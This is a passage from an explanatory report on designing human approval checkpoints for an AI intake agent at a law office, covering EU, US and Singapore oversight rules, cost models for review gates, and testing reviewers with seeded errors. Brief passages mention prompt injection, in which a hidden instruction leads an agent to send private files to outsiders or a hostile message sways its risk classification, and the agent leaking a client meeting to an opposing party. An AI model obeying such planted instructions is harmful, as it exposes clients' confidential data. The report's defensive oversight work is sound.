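Accurate labels can still mislead an office that uses them carelessly. A mail server could fairly label its sending tool as non-destructive, because sending a letter adds a message and deletes nothing. If the office required approval only for destructive tools, the Reyes letter would go out unreviewed. Labels on single tools also don't show which combinations are dangerous. A tool that searches email is fairly safe alone, but an agent that can also read messages from strangers and write to outsiders might follow a hidden instruction to send private files to outsiders. The post therefore recommends using labels to help decide when to ask for approval, and relying on network controls or isolation for guarantees.

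The office could place a program between the agent and its MCP servers to hold certain calls until a person approves or rejects them. Ou lists several products that intercept calls this way. An office that installs one should also remove the agent's direct logins to the mailbox, calendar and case database, because the program can hold only the calls that pass through it.

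## What laws and professional rules require of human review

The Model Context Protocol leaves human approval to whoever builds the software, while laws and professional rules place duties on people and organisations, such as the company that sells an agent, the office that runs it and the lawyer who answers for its work. Four texts matter most for office agents. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts making important decisions about people without human involvement. The American Bar Association (ABA) has explained how US lawyers' professional duties apply to AI tools, and Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026.

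| Text | Who reviews | What, and when | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | People chosen by the organisation that uses the system | The system's operation, while it is in use | Disregard, override or reverse an output; stop the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person acting for the organisation that decides | A decision with serious effects, before it takes effect or when the affected person contests it | Change the decision |
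| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | The lawyer responsible for the work | The tool's output, before relying on it | Complete |
| Singapore's framework | People chosen by the organisation | Actions at checkpoints that the organisation defines, before they go ahead | Withhold approval |

Only the two EU laws are directly binding. ABA opinions interpret model rules, of which each state adopts its own version, and Singapore's framework is guidance. All four texts set out what people should do, but none is evidence that the required review catches errors.

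Ms Reyes's ninety-day letter shows that her case is in the United States, so neither EU law would normally apply to the office in the example. A firm in Dublin using the same agent would have to consider both.

### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 is mostly about design. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the developers who put AI systems on the market, to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The provider can build safeguards into the system or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to implement. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary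 competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. It explicitly requires confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and migration. For other systems, oversight must fit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. This could be interpreted to mean, though it is not a settled rule, that review after the action is enough for a calendar entry but hardly enough for a letter, which a reviewer can't usefully override once it is sent.

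Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system's output. This is a modest requirement, because someone can know about the tendency and still approve a proposed date of 17 December without opening the letter. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for reducing the bias unevenly between providers and deployers. This matters because the provider can improve the approval screen, but only the office using the system can decide how many proposals its lawyer has to review on a Monday morning.

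These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates. If an office agent is high-risk at all, the 2027 date will almost certainly apply.

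### Why much clerical work falls outside the high-risk class

Annex III lists purposes such as selecting job applicants, deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and assisting judges. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends. A provider can't change that classification just by requiring a person to review the system's output. The guidelines, published in May, were still a draft in early September, so the details may change.

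A law firm's intake agent appears to be outside the class. The entry on justice covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The draft excludes tools for the parties and their lawyers, because lawyers do not act on the court's behalf.

Annex III also lists systems that allocate tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour or personal traits. This might cover an agent that routes cases within the firm by scoring each lawyer's past behaviour, but probably not one that gives Ms Reyes's case to whichever employment lawyer is free.

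Some systems with a listed purpose are exempt because they don't materially influence a decision. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four grounds in Article 6(3), and a system needs only one:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
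- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

A system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or behaviour, doesn't qualify for any of these exemptions. The provider judges whether its own system qualifies and must document its reasoning.

The examples for courts in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* show how a small added function can change the answer.

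| A court's AI system | Draft treatment | Added function that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigns cases by judges' specialisms, workload and holidays | Outside the class, as an ancillary administrative task | Assessing whether the court has jurisdiction |
| Sorts incoming claims by type | Exempt | Recommending whether to admit a claim |
| Extracts facts from similar claims and groups them | Could be exempt | Suggesting text for the judgment from earlier outcomes |
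| Transcribes hearings | Outside the class | Selecting the key arguments |

Sending out documents and checking the payment of court fees also count as ancillary. In the second row, the exemption does not apply even if court staff later review the recommendation. The draft applies the same reasoning to labels. Software can file visa documents under "travel itinerary", but marking a document "less useful" is a judgement that may affect the outcome.

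Under the European Commission's draft, the linked actions of an agentic system count as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a vendor can't avoid the rules by splitting an agent into harmless-looking parts. An agent that sorts benefit applications, drafts refusals for the weak ones and updates the records could therefore be high-risk, even though sorting alone might be exempt.

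A task may need a checkpoint even if the system doing it is "not high-risk", because the class depends on a system's purpose and a system outside it can still make a serious error. For example, the draft excludes chatbots on court websites that tell the public about deadlines. Someone could lose their claim because such a chatbot gave a wrong date, just as Ms Reyes could lose hers because of 17 December.

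Other laws can still require human review. The same draft describes 2025 amendments to the EU's rules on settling consumer disputes out of court. When automated means influence the outcome of a dispute or the decision whether to take it on, the parties must be told and can ask for a person to review the outcome. This is one of the few rules that expressly cover intake decisions, although it exempts purely administrative tasks.

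### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as an automatic refusal of credit does. An organisation can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

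A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person has to approve it. In guidelines adopted in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities explained that human involvement must be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the software's results without really influencing them, the decision is still solely automated. An office whose lawyer approves refusals without reading them may therefore be in the same legal position as if no lawyer had been involved.

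The Court of Justice of the European Union extended the idea in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A loan applicant with a poor score was refused by a bank and asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed only the general method. It argued that it supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

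The Court rejected this argument. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not obtain an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank usually could not give one.

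### Does SCHUFA reach an agent's routing decision?

This is a matter of interpretation, since SCHUFA concerned credit scores, not routing. The answer probably depends on what happens after the agent sorts the message.

The closest parallel to the SCHUFA case is an agent that rates each enquiry by its chance of success before a lawyer decides which clients to accept. If the lawyer declines nearly every enquiry with a low rating, the rating may be the real decision, as the credit score was. But SCHUFA produced the score and a bank acted on it, whereas the law office would do both. The office would therefore be responsible whether the rating or the lawyer's choice counted as the decision, and a court might ask only whether the lawyer's involvement was meaningful.

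As with Claude Code's permission prompts, a high rate of agreement wouldn't show whether the lawyer relied too much on the ratings. The lawyer's recorded reasons for each refusal would be better evidence.

When the agent files Ms Reyes's enquiry under deliveries, no lawyer sees it, so the office can conclude with little help from SCHUFA that the processing was solely automated. It is harder to tell whether this was a decision with a significant effect. In her favour, the Court read "decision" broadly, and she could lose her right to sue. The office could answer that it made a filing mistake, not a decision about her, and that she could have gone to another lawyer. Giving her case to one competent employment lawyer rather than another seems unlikely to meet the test.

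Even if Article 22 applies, Ms Reyes can't contest a decision she doesn't know about. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions of this kind, but she wouldn't learn from a general privacy notice that her own message had gone astray.

### What American lawyers owe their clients

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, explains how the ABA's model rules of professional conduct apply to generative AI. Lawyers must understand a tool's abilities and limits well enough to use it competently, and must check its output. How much they check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has compared a tool's summaries of a sample of contracts with the originals, and found the summaries accurate, may not need to reread every contract in the full set. The lawyer remains fully responsible for the work at any level of review.

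The opinion is stricter about tasks that require a lawyer's own judgement, such as giving clients legal advice or negotiating their claims. Lawyers may not leave these to a tool alone. This restriction doesn't seem to cover a message confirming that the office has received Ms Reyes's enquiry, but it probably covers a reply that gives 7 December as her last day to sue, because even if the date is correct, the reply applies a legal rule to her facts.

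The duty to supervise extends to people who never use the tool. The model rules require a firm's managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that everyone complies with the lawyers' professional obligations, and the opinion applies this to AI through clear policies and training. Rule 5.3, which covers help from nonlawyers, was written for people such as paralegals and outside contractors, so it applies to software only by analogy. Under that rule, a lawyer with supervisory authority is responsible for misconduct if they learn of it in time to avoid or limit the harm but fail to take reasonable action.

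That provision is a poor fit for an overnight agent, because no lawyer knows about a wrong calendar entry until someone looks. The stronger complaint would be that the firm had no reasonable arrangement for checking entries. The supervision rules require only "reasonable efforts," so a single wrong date wouldn't prove a breach, although it might still lead to a malpractice claim. Sullivan & Cromwell had the policy and the training when its motion went out with invented citations, which shows that lawyers' practice can differ greatly from a written arrangement.

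Guidance on agents that act, rather than draft, seems scarce. The Florida Bar came close in Ethics Opinion 24-1 (January 2024), which covers chatbots that talk to prospective clients. A lawyer who uses one must tell people they are dealing with an AI program, and the Bar warns that an overly welcoming chatbot may give legal advice or create a lawyer–client relationship by accident. But the opinion doesn't cover software that also opens the case, assigns it and enters the deadline.

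Court rules from 2025 also focus on generated material. Under California's Rule 10.430, courts that allow generative AI must adopt a policy requiring staff and judges to take reasonable steps to verify what the AI produces and correct any errors. This is straightforward for a draft letter, but there may be no document to verify when an agent changes a status field or moves a message to another queue.

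Signature rules leave a similar gap. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each court paper filed for a represented client, and by presenting the paper, the lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry. The lawyer who signs a complaint for Ms Reyes must therefore review it before filing, but no comparable rule requires anyone to sign the calendar entry that determines whether the complaint is on time.

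### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority developed the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which deals with actions more directly. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) describes it as guidance for all organisations that deploy agents in Singapore, and CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* calls it a best-practice guide.

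Singapore's framework for agentic AI has four parts: limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and helping end users act responsibly. Under the second part, organisations should define "significant checkpoints at which human approval is required", according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*. This describes an approval gate, since a person approves the action before it happens. The word "significant" implies that many actions can proceed without approval.

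This approach suits clerical agents better than the AI Act's list of purposes does. An office could decide that a letter about a legal deadline needs approval without first working out whether intake counts as the administration of justice. The first part of the framework also calls for limits on an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, so an office that follows both parts would combine required approvals with restrictions such as a mail login that only allows drafts.

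An organisation could show a checkpoint for every action even if the person approving them read nothing. Whether that person was "meaningfully" accountable depends on what the screen showed, how much time they had and whether they could realistically have refused.

### Green's objection and the case for a named reviewer

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that they assume people can do the overseeing, which the evidence doesn't support. People often follow bad advice from an algorithm and override good advice. Requiring oversight then gives governments a reason to adopt flawed systems they might otherwise reject. It also lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the human overseers. IAPP's *EU AI Act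 shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a related complaint that too many people treat a human overseer as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

The false diabetes diagnosis in London illustrates the shift in blame from software to people. The software invented the diagnosis, but the health service's spokesperson called it a one-off human error.

The experiments on approval screens and drafts support a narrow version of Green's first premise, that an office can't assume a reviewer will catch most errors merely because a rule requires review. The premise is too strong if it means that people can't review AI output at all, because reviewers in those experiments caught some errors and did better when they could see the facts they needed. Green's claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is harder to test, since nobody can observe which systems governments would have rejected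 without those rules.

Defenders of human review can reply that it does more than catch errors. A named person with the power to change a decision can also hear objections, explain what happened and correct mistakes. Article 22 secures this through the rights to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision. Professional discipline does something similar for lawyers. When review failed at Sullivan & Cromwell, the court still knew which firm was responsible for the motion.

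This reply is a strong one, but it justifies less than the oversight rules often promise. Accountability after the event helps only if the affected person learns of the mistake while someone can still repair it, which for Ms Reyes means before the end of 7 December. The named person also needs the power and time to intervene, because a paralegal who can't stop the agent, or has ten seconds for each proposal, is mainly there to take the blame.

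Green would instead put the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify the use and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification. A private law office has no such public process, but its partners could still demand the evidence. Before accepting a lawyer's approval as a safeguard, they might ask how many wrong dates their lawyers catch in a queue of thirty.

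## Planning checkpoints for a law-office intake agent

An approval gate takes a reviewer's time on every action, but it prevents a loss only when the action is wrong and the reviewer notices. If the partners know how many wrong dates their lawyers catch in a queue of thirty, they can work out where a gate is worth having.

### When a gate pays

Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the chance that the reviewer catches the error. Each review costs *r*. The reviewer also wrongly stops a share *f* of the correct actions, and each such stop costs *W*.

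Without a gate, the expected loss per action is *p* × *L*. With one, the office pays for the review, still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, and sometimes pays for a wrongful stop:

*r* + *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *W*

The gate pays when this total is smaller than *p* × *L*, which simplifies to:

*p* × *c* × *L* > *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *W*

*L* should include only the loss that a less burdensome checkpoint would not prevent. If a paralegal would correct a misspelled name on Monday anyway, stopping the agent on Friday night prevents almost no loss. The burden of review should include delay as well as the reviewer's time.

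*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) set out a similar calculation for software deciding whether to ask its user a question. Its example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment.

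Horvitz gave each possible outcome a value between 0 and 1. The values below are invented to show how the method works.

| LookOut's response | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Fills in the appointment | 1 | 0 |
| Asks | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Does nothing | 0.3 | 1 |

If the user wants an appointment with probability *q*, filling in the appointment has an expected value of *q*, asking has 0.9*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*), and doing nothing has 0.3*q* + (1 − *q*). With these values, LookOut should do nothing when *q* is below 25%, ask when it is between 25% and 89%, and fill in the appointment when it is above 89%. The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted appointment window is more annoying, so LookOut should require a higher probability before opening one.

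LookOut's users knew whether they wanted an appointment, so Horvitz could assume that asking them would give the right answer. A lawyer can approve a wrong deadline, so the rule for a gate must also include the catch rate *c*.

When a message did not give a clear date, LookOut showed the user the likely week instead of guessing a day. The intake agent could similarly enter an unclear deadline as "unconfirmed". When the user ignored a question, LookOut waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. That is polite for an optional offer of help, but a question about Ms Reyes's deadline has to stay open until someone answers it.

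### An invented day in dollars

Suppose the agent carries out 300 actions in a day: 270 record edits, 25 routings, and 5 filings to courts or agencies. Each review costs $3. These figures are invented, and the calculation excludes wrongful stops for now.

| Action | Number | Share wrong | Loss per error | Expected loss per action | Catch rate needed to cover a $3 review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
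| Record edit | 270 | 1% | $40 | $0.40 | None is high enough |
| Routing | 25 | 2% | $600 | $12 | 25% |
| Outgoing filing | 5 | 3% | $20,000 | $600 | 0.5% |

Without review, errors cost the office an average of $3,408 a day. If people review all 300 actions and catch 10% of the errors, they avoid about $341 in losses but spend $900 on reviews, a net loss of about $559. If they review only the routings and filings and catch 50% of the errors in them, they avoid $1,650 in losses and spend $90, a net gain of $1,560.

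This comparison changes the number of reviews and the catch rate at the same time. The table below separates them.

| Catch rate | Reviewing edits | Reviewing routings | Reviewing filings | Reviewing all 300 | Reviewing routings and filings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$799 | −$45 | +$285 | −$559 | +$240 |
| 25% | −$783 | $0 | +$735 | −$48 | +$735 |
| 50% | −$756 | +$75 | +$1,485 | +$804 | +$1,560 |

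Dropping the review of edits accounts for about $800 of the improvement from −$559 to +$1,560. The other $1,320 depends on reviewers catching five times as many errors once their queue is shorter. The office can't assume they will, since the participants in Yan's experiment did no better with fewer prompts. At a catch rate of 10%, the gate on filings still pays for itself, but the gate on routings loses money by itself.

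A $3 review is also too short for a lawyer to check a court filing. At $325 an hour, $3 buys about 33 seconds, which was the median decision time on the ledger screen that Hossain and colleagues tested. A 20-minute review would cost about $108, so the gate would need a catch rate of 18% to pay for itself. But if the longer review raises the catch rate from 10% to 50%, it avoids a further $240 in expected losses per filing. The office should therefore use much of the time it saves on edits to read filings more carefully.

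Wrongful stops matter most for routings. People using the ledger screen refused about 14% of harmless requests. At that rate and a 50% catch rate, the gate on routings loses money if each wrongful stop costs more than about $22, or around four minutes of the lawyer's time. With a $3 review, the gate on filings would still save money unless each wrongful stop cost more than about $2,150.

The gate on filings will also look useless on most days, because with five filings a day and a 3% error rate, about 86% of days have no wrong filing to catch. An office that judged the gate by two weeks without errors might remove it and miss the next wrong filing.

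### What the sum leaves out

The averages can hide the actions that matter most. The $40 loss for a wrong edit is plausible only if none of the 270 edits sets a deadline. An edit that puts 17 December in Ms Reyes's record could cost $20,000 if it is wrong. If 1% of such edits are wrong, the expected loss is $200 per edit, and a $3 review breaks even if it catches just 1.5% of the errors. The office should therefore group actions by their consequences, even when the agent uses the same tool for all of them.

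The result also depends on whose losses the office counts. If the agent files Ms Reyes's enquiry under deliveries, the office loses a possible fee, but she may lose her right to sue. Some harms can't sensibly be given a money value, such as the breach of confidence when the agent told Harlow Freight about "the Reyes meeting", which the office can't undo. Legal duties also set a minimum, so a lawyer who has to check a court filing must do so even if the sum comes out negative.

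An early error can also make all the later steps look right. If the agent records the wrong date of receipt for Ms Reyes's letter, the case record, the calendar and the reply will all give 17 December. Three reviewers who each compare the agent's date in one place with its date in another will all find that the dates agree. If each instead had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time. Adding reviewers helps little unless one of them checks the letter itself.

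### When to ask during a task

The cost rule treats each action separately, but a mistake in one intake step affects the later ones. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models when an agent should pause during a multi-step task to let its user confirm the work so far.

They began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as planning a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, which is how most of these products work. People usually went through four stages:

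1. Confirm: they checked whether the result looked right.
2. Diagnose: if it didn't, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
3. Correct: they told the agent what to change.
4. Redo: they waited while the agent repeated the work from that point.

The model gives each stage a duration and each step a probability of success. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and the agent will next pause after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is then:

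time to confirm *j* + P(no error) × best time from *j* + the sum, for each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, of P(first error at *m*) × (time to inspect steps *i* + 1 to *m*, correct *m* and redo *m* to *j* + best time from *m* − 1)

Pausing later means fewer confirmations but more steps to inspect and redo when something is wrong. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time. To find the fastest schedule, the software works backwards from the last step, where there is always a check, and calculates the best next pause from each earlier point.

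In the experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's schedule and a single check at the end. The model's schedule cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%), and 81% of participants preferred it. It reduced the time by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but the extra pauses made the task 4.5% slower when the mistake came late.

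The 13.5% saving probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use, because every run in the comparison contained a mistake. At the success rates Zhou and colleagues used in the model, about a third of runs would contain no mistakes, and extra pauses would only add time to those runs.

The model also assumes that people recognise mistakes when they check, although participants in the first study failed to identify one in 5 of 40 trials. Once a step passes, the model treats every earlier step as correct. In Ms Reyes's case, a lawyer might confirm the reply because its date matches the calendar, and the model would then treat the date of receipt as verified too. The model counts only time, so it doesn't account for the difference between a letter the office can't recall and a shopping cart the agent can refill. Zhou and colleagues leave compulsory checks for high-stakes actions to future work.

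For the law office, the most useful finding from the experiment is that pausing early saved time when the mistake came early. Someone should therefore check the facts that the agent takes from a message before it uses them. An early check also lets the reviewer compare the date with Ms Reyes's letter before the agent copies it into three other places.

### The checkpoint plan

The plan below applies the cost rule and the early check to the invented office. Its time limits are starting points that the office would adjust after testing.

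| Action | Worst plausible error | Reversible until | Checkpoint | Who decides | What they see | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract facts from a new enquiry | The agent treats 18 September as the date of receipt | Another step uses the date | Approval gate before the facts are available to later steps | Paralegal | The message and the letter beside each extracted fact | Later steps wait; a second paralegal gets the task at noon |
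| Send an acknowledgement | It goes to Harlow Freight | It arrives | Automated check of the fixed text and the sender's address | Software, under a rule a lawyer approved | A weekly sample goes to the lawyer | No answer needed; a failed check holds the message |
| Search for conflicts and accept the case | The search misses Harlow Freight under a related company's name | The office takes on the client | Approval gate; the software repeats the search just before opening the case | Lawyer | Search terms, exact matches and near matches | The case stays closed; a second lawyer gets the request the same day |
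| Assign the case | It goes to a lawyer who is on leave | The delay harms the client | Review after the action: the receiving lawyer accepts or returns it | Receiving lawyer | The confirmed facts and the time limit | After one working day, it goes to the office manager |
| Edit an ordinary case field | The record has the wrong phone number | Another system or person uses it | Review of a sample after the action | Paralegal | The old value, the new value and the source | The sample stays open for the office manager |
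| Enter or change a deadline | The calendar shows 17 December | Someone relies on it | Approval gate before the entry becomes "confirmed" | Paralegal; a lawyer if the two dates differ | The letter first, and the agent's date only after the paralegal has entered one | The entry stays "unconfirmed"; a lawyer gets an alert the next morning, then a partner |
| Send a letter about the client's rights | Ms Reyes reads that she has until 17 December | It arrives | Approval gate | Lawyer | The exact letter, recipient and attachments, with her own letter beside them | The draft stays unsent; a second lawyer gets it the next working day |
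| File a document with a court or agency | The wrong version goes in | The court or agency receives it | Approval gate | Lawyer responsible for the case | The final document, its destination and the time left | A second lawyer gets a phone call well before the deadline |
| Mark a message as needing no attention | Ms Reyes's enquiry ends up under deliveries | Her time to sue runs out | Full review of unknown senders; random sample of the rest | Paralegal | The original message without the agent's label | The office manager gets the unread messages the next morning |
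| Delete records or change access rights | The agent erases a client's file | The last usable backup expires | The agent's login blocks the action | A person does it by hand | The records and any backup | Nothing changes |

This arrangement resembles the approval gate that Huang and Zhou propose but do not test in their paper. Their software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. They sort actions by how reversible they are and how much damage an error could do. They also warn that overly fine categories make the sorting a burden to maintain, which is a reason to keep the office's plan to about ten rows.

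The plan departs from AWS's baseline, which lets an agent read records without approval but requires one reviewer to approve even low-risk changes. In the hypothetical day, reviewing these changes would cost $810 and prevent at most $108 in losses. Checking a weekly sample would show whether the assumed 1% error rate and $40 loss were realistic.

AWS also advises using fixed rules to decide which checkpoint applies, because a hostile message could lead a language model to classify an action as low-risk. This advice suits the office, which could, for example, require a lawyer to review every outgoing message that contains a date, an attachment or a recipient other than the original sender. The rule would sometimes stop a harmless message, but the wording of Ms Reyes's email could not create an exception.

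The acknowledgement tells Ms Reyes on Friday night that the office has her message but has not yet agreed to represent her, and that any time limit continues to run. Her deadline is 80 days away, so the rest can wait until Monday. If the software finds a time limit shorter than 14 days, or one without a date of receipt, it alerts the lawyer on call.

Routing has no separate checkpoint because the receiving lawyer has to read the case anyway. If that lawyer returns misrouted cases promptly, this check takes little extra time. It can't catch enquiries that never reach a lawyer, so the office needs another check for those.

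### Messages the agent sets aside

Nobody normally looks at a message that the agent has marked as needing no attention. The office could review a random sample of these messages to estimate how often the agent marks them wrongly, but reviewing one in five would give Ms Reyes's enquiry only a 20% chance of being seen.

The cost rule suggests reading more than a sample of the set-aside messages at first. Suppose one in 500 is a real enquiry, and missing it causes a $20,000 loss, including the loss to the sender. The expected loss is then $40 per message. If a reviewer catches half of these errors, each review costs $3 and avoids a $20 loss on average.

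At this catch rate, full review is worthwhile as long as at least about one message in 3,300 is a missed enquiry. Showing that the rate is lower would take a long time, because the office would need to review around 10,000 randomly chosen messages without finding an error. If a reviewer finds no errors in *n* such messages, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% interval).

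The risk of missing a new client's enquiry varies by sender. A newsletter the office has subscribed to for years is unlikely to contain one. The plan therefore has the paralegal read every set-aside message from an unknown sender and a random tenth of the rest. The paralegal shouldn't see the agent's label before judging a message. If the sample turns up an enquiry from a known sender, someone should read the whole group it came from.

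### A limit on reviews per person

Even a sensible set of gates can produce too many review requests. Reviewing all 300 actions in the hypothetical day at 33 seconds each would take one person about two and three-quarter hours without a break. AWS advises checking workflow records for signs of reviewer fatigue but does not suggest a maximum number of reviews.

The office can base its daily limit on the time available for checking. If a careful check of the facts and the deadline takes six minutes, and the paralegal has an hour for it each morning, the limit is ten enquiries. If other work cuts into that hour, the limit has to fall. Both checks should be on one screen so that the paralegal opens the letter only once.

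The office should then test whether ten items is too many. If reviewers catch noticeably fewer planted errors in the last three items than in the first three, it should lower the limit or add a break. It should vary where it plants the errors so that the harder ones do not all come at the end.

When the queue reaches the limit, extra items should go to another trained reviewer. If nobody is available, the agent should stop preparing new cases and send only acknowledgements and urgent alerts. Otherwise the paralegal would have to choose between a growing backlog and approving requests without reading them.

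### Testing before launch

The office should begin with each irreversible effect and list every way the agent could cause it. "An email leaves the office" has more causes than the mail tool:

- a calendar invitation that emails everyone invited
- a change of case status that triggers a welcome message
- a shared document that notifies its new reader
- an automatic reminder based on a date the agent entered
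- a standing permission for appointment confirmations
- a script that uses a mail password stored elsewhere.

A tester then tries each route in a copy of the system with invented clients and test addresses. The test passes only if the software blocks the action or holds it for the right person. The tester should also reject a request, let another expire, and edit an approved letter to see whether it still goes out. The office should repeat these tests whenever it adds a tool or the supplier updates the agent, because either can open a new route.

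Next, the agent processes a set of old messages several times each. The office already knows the correct outcomes, so it can estimate *p* for each kind of action. The set should include awkward cases, such as an existing client with a new dispute or a letter that arrived weeks before the email. Small tests can mislead here too, because 100 routings without an error are still compatible with an error rate of about 3%.

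The catch rate needs its own test, in which reviewers work through a queue with seeded errors. Researchers have run a similar test in a hospital's breast-screening service, and many airports use such tests routinely. The cancers and weapons these screeners look for are rare.

### What radiology and airports show about seeded errors

For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 normal, to a hospital's normal breast-screening work over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were tests, and none reported recognising one. They missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Six of them later read the same cases in a laboratory session where half of the images showed cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers.

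Each of the 15 missed cancers was visible enough for at least one of the six readers to find it in the laboratory, and seven were found by all six. Rarity is a likely reason for the difference, since only about 1% of the images in the clinic showed cancer, even with the test cases added. But the setting changed too, so Evans and colleagues could not isolate the effect of rarity. With 50 cancers, the 95% interval for the clinical miss rate is about 19% to 44%.

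The law office should therefore measure its catch rate by planting a few errors in ordinary work, rather than trust a rate from a training session in which half of the items are wrong. In the invented day, about 2% of the routings and filings are wrong. Adding ten planted errors a month to 600 real items would raise this to nearly 4%, and reviewers would still find nothing wrong with most items.

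Evans and colleagues also had to stop the test cases from affecting real patients. They gave each case an invented name and number, blocked it from official reporting, and revealed that it was a test only when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal result. At the law office, a seeded error should exist only in the approval queue, with an invented client and no connection to the software that sends letters or changes the calendar. Once the reviewer approves or rejects it, the queue should discard it and immediately display a notice that it was a test, before anyone tries to phone the client.

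In the airport version, X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives or bombs onto pictures of passengers' bags, and the software records whether the security officer notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a detection rate of 88% at the airport studied. At many airports, European rules require officers who score too low to take more training and pass a test before they return to screening.

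The 88% may overstate how well officers would find real weapons. When 51 officers rated 600 of the test images, they said 34% looked artificial or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of the images with a weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a weapon in a bag. An officer who learns to spot clumsy test images could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

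The best seeded errors for the law office are therefore mistakes the agent made in testing, reused with invented clients. One good test is a deadline that is ten days late because the agent counted from the date of the email. A deadline in 1926 would be too obvious to test the reviewer.

Planting many more errors to keep reviewers alert is a less promising idea. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested this in a laboratory with people who were not radiologists. Adding known targets raised the share of images with something to find from 4% to 44%. Participants found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe compared this method with having two people read each image, and only 14 people did the initial searching in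 each of their two experiments, so they could have missed a modest benefit. They also cite studies in which short bursts of frequent targets improved the judgement of cancer screeners and baggage officers. For now, the office has better reason to use planted errors to measure reviewers' performance than to keep them alert, and it should count wrongful stops as well as catches.

### When to tighten or remove a gate

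After launch, the office should record how many seeded errors reviewers catch, how many correct actions they reject, how long they take, and whether they open the source. A second person has to check a sample of the rejections to determine whether each was justified.

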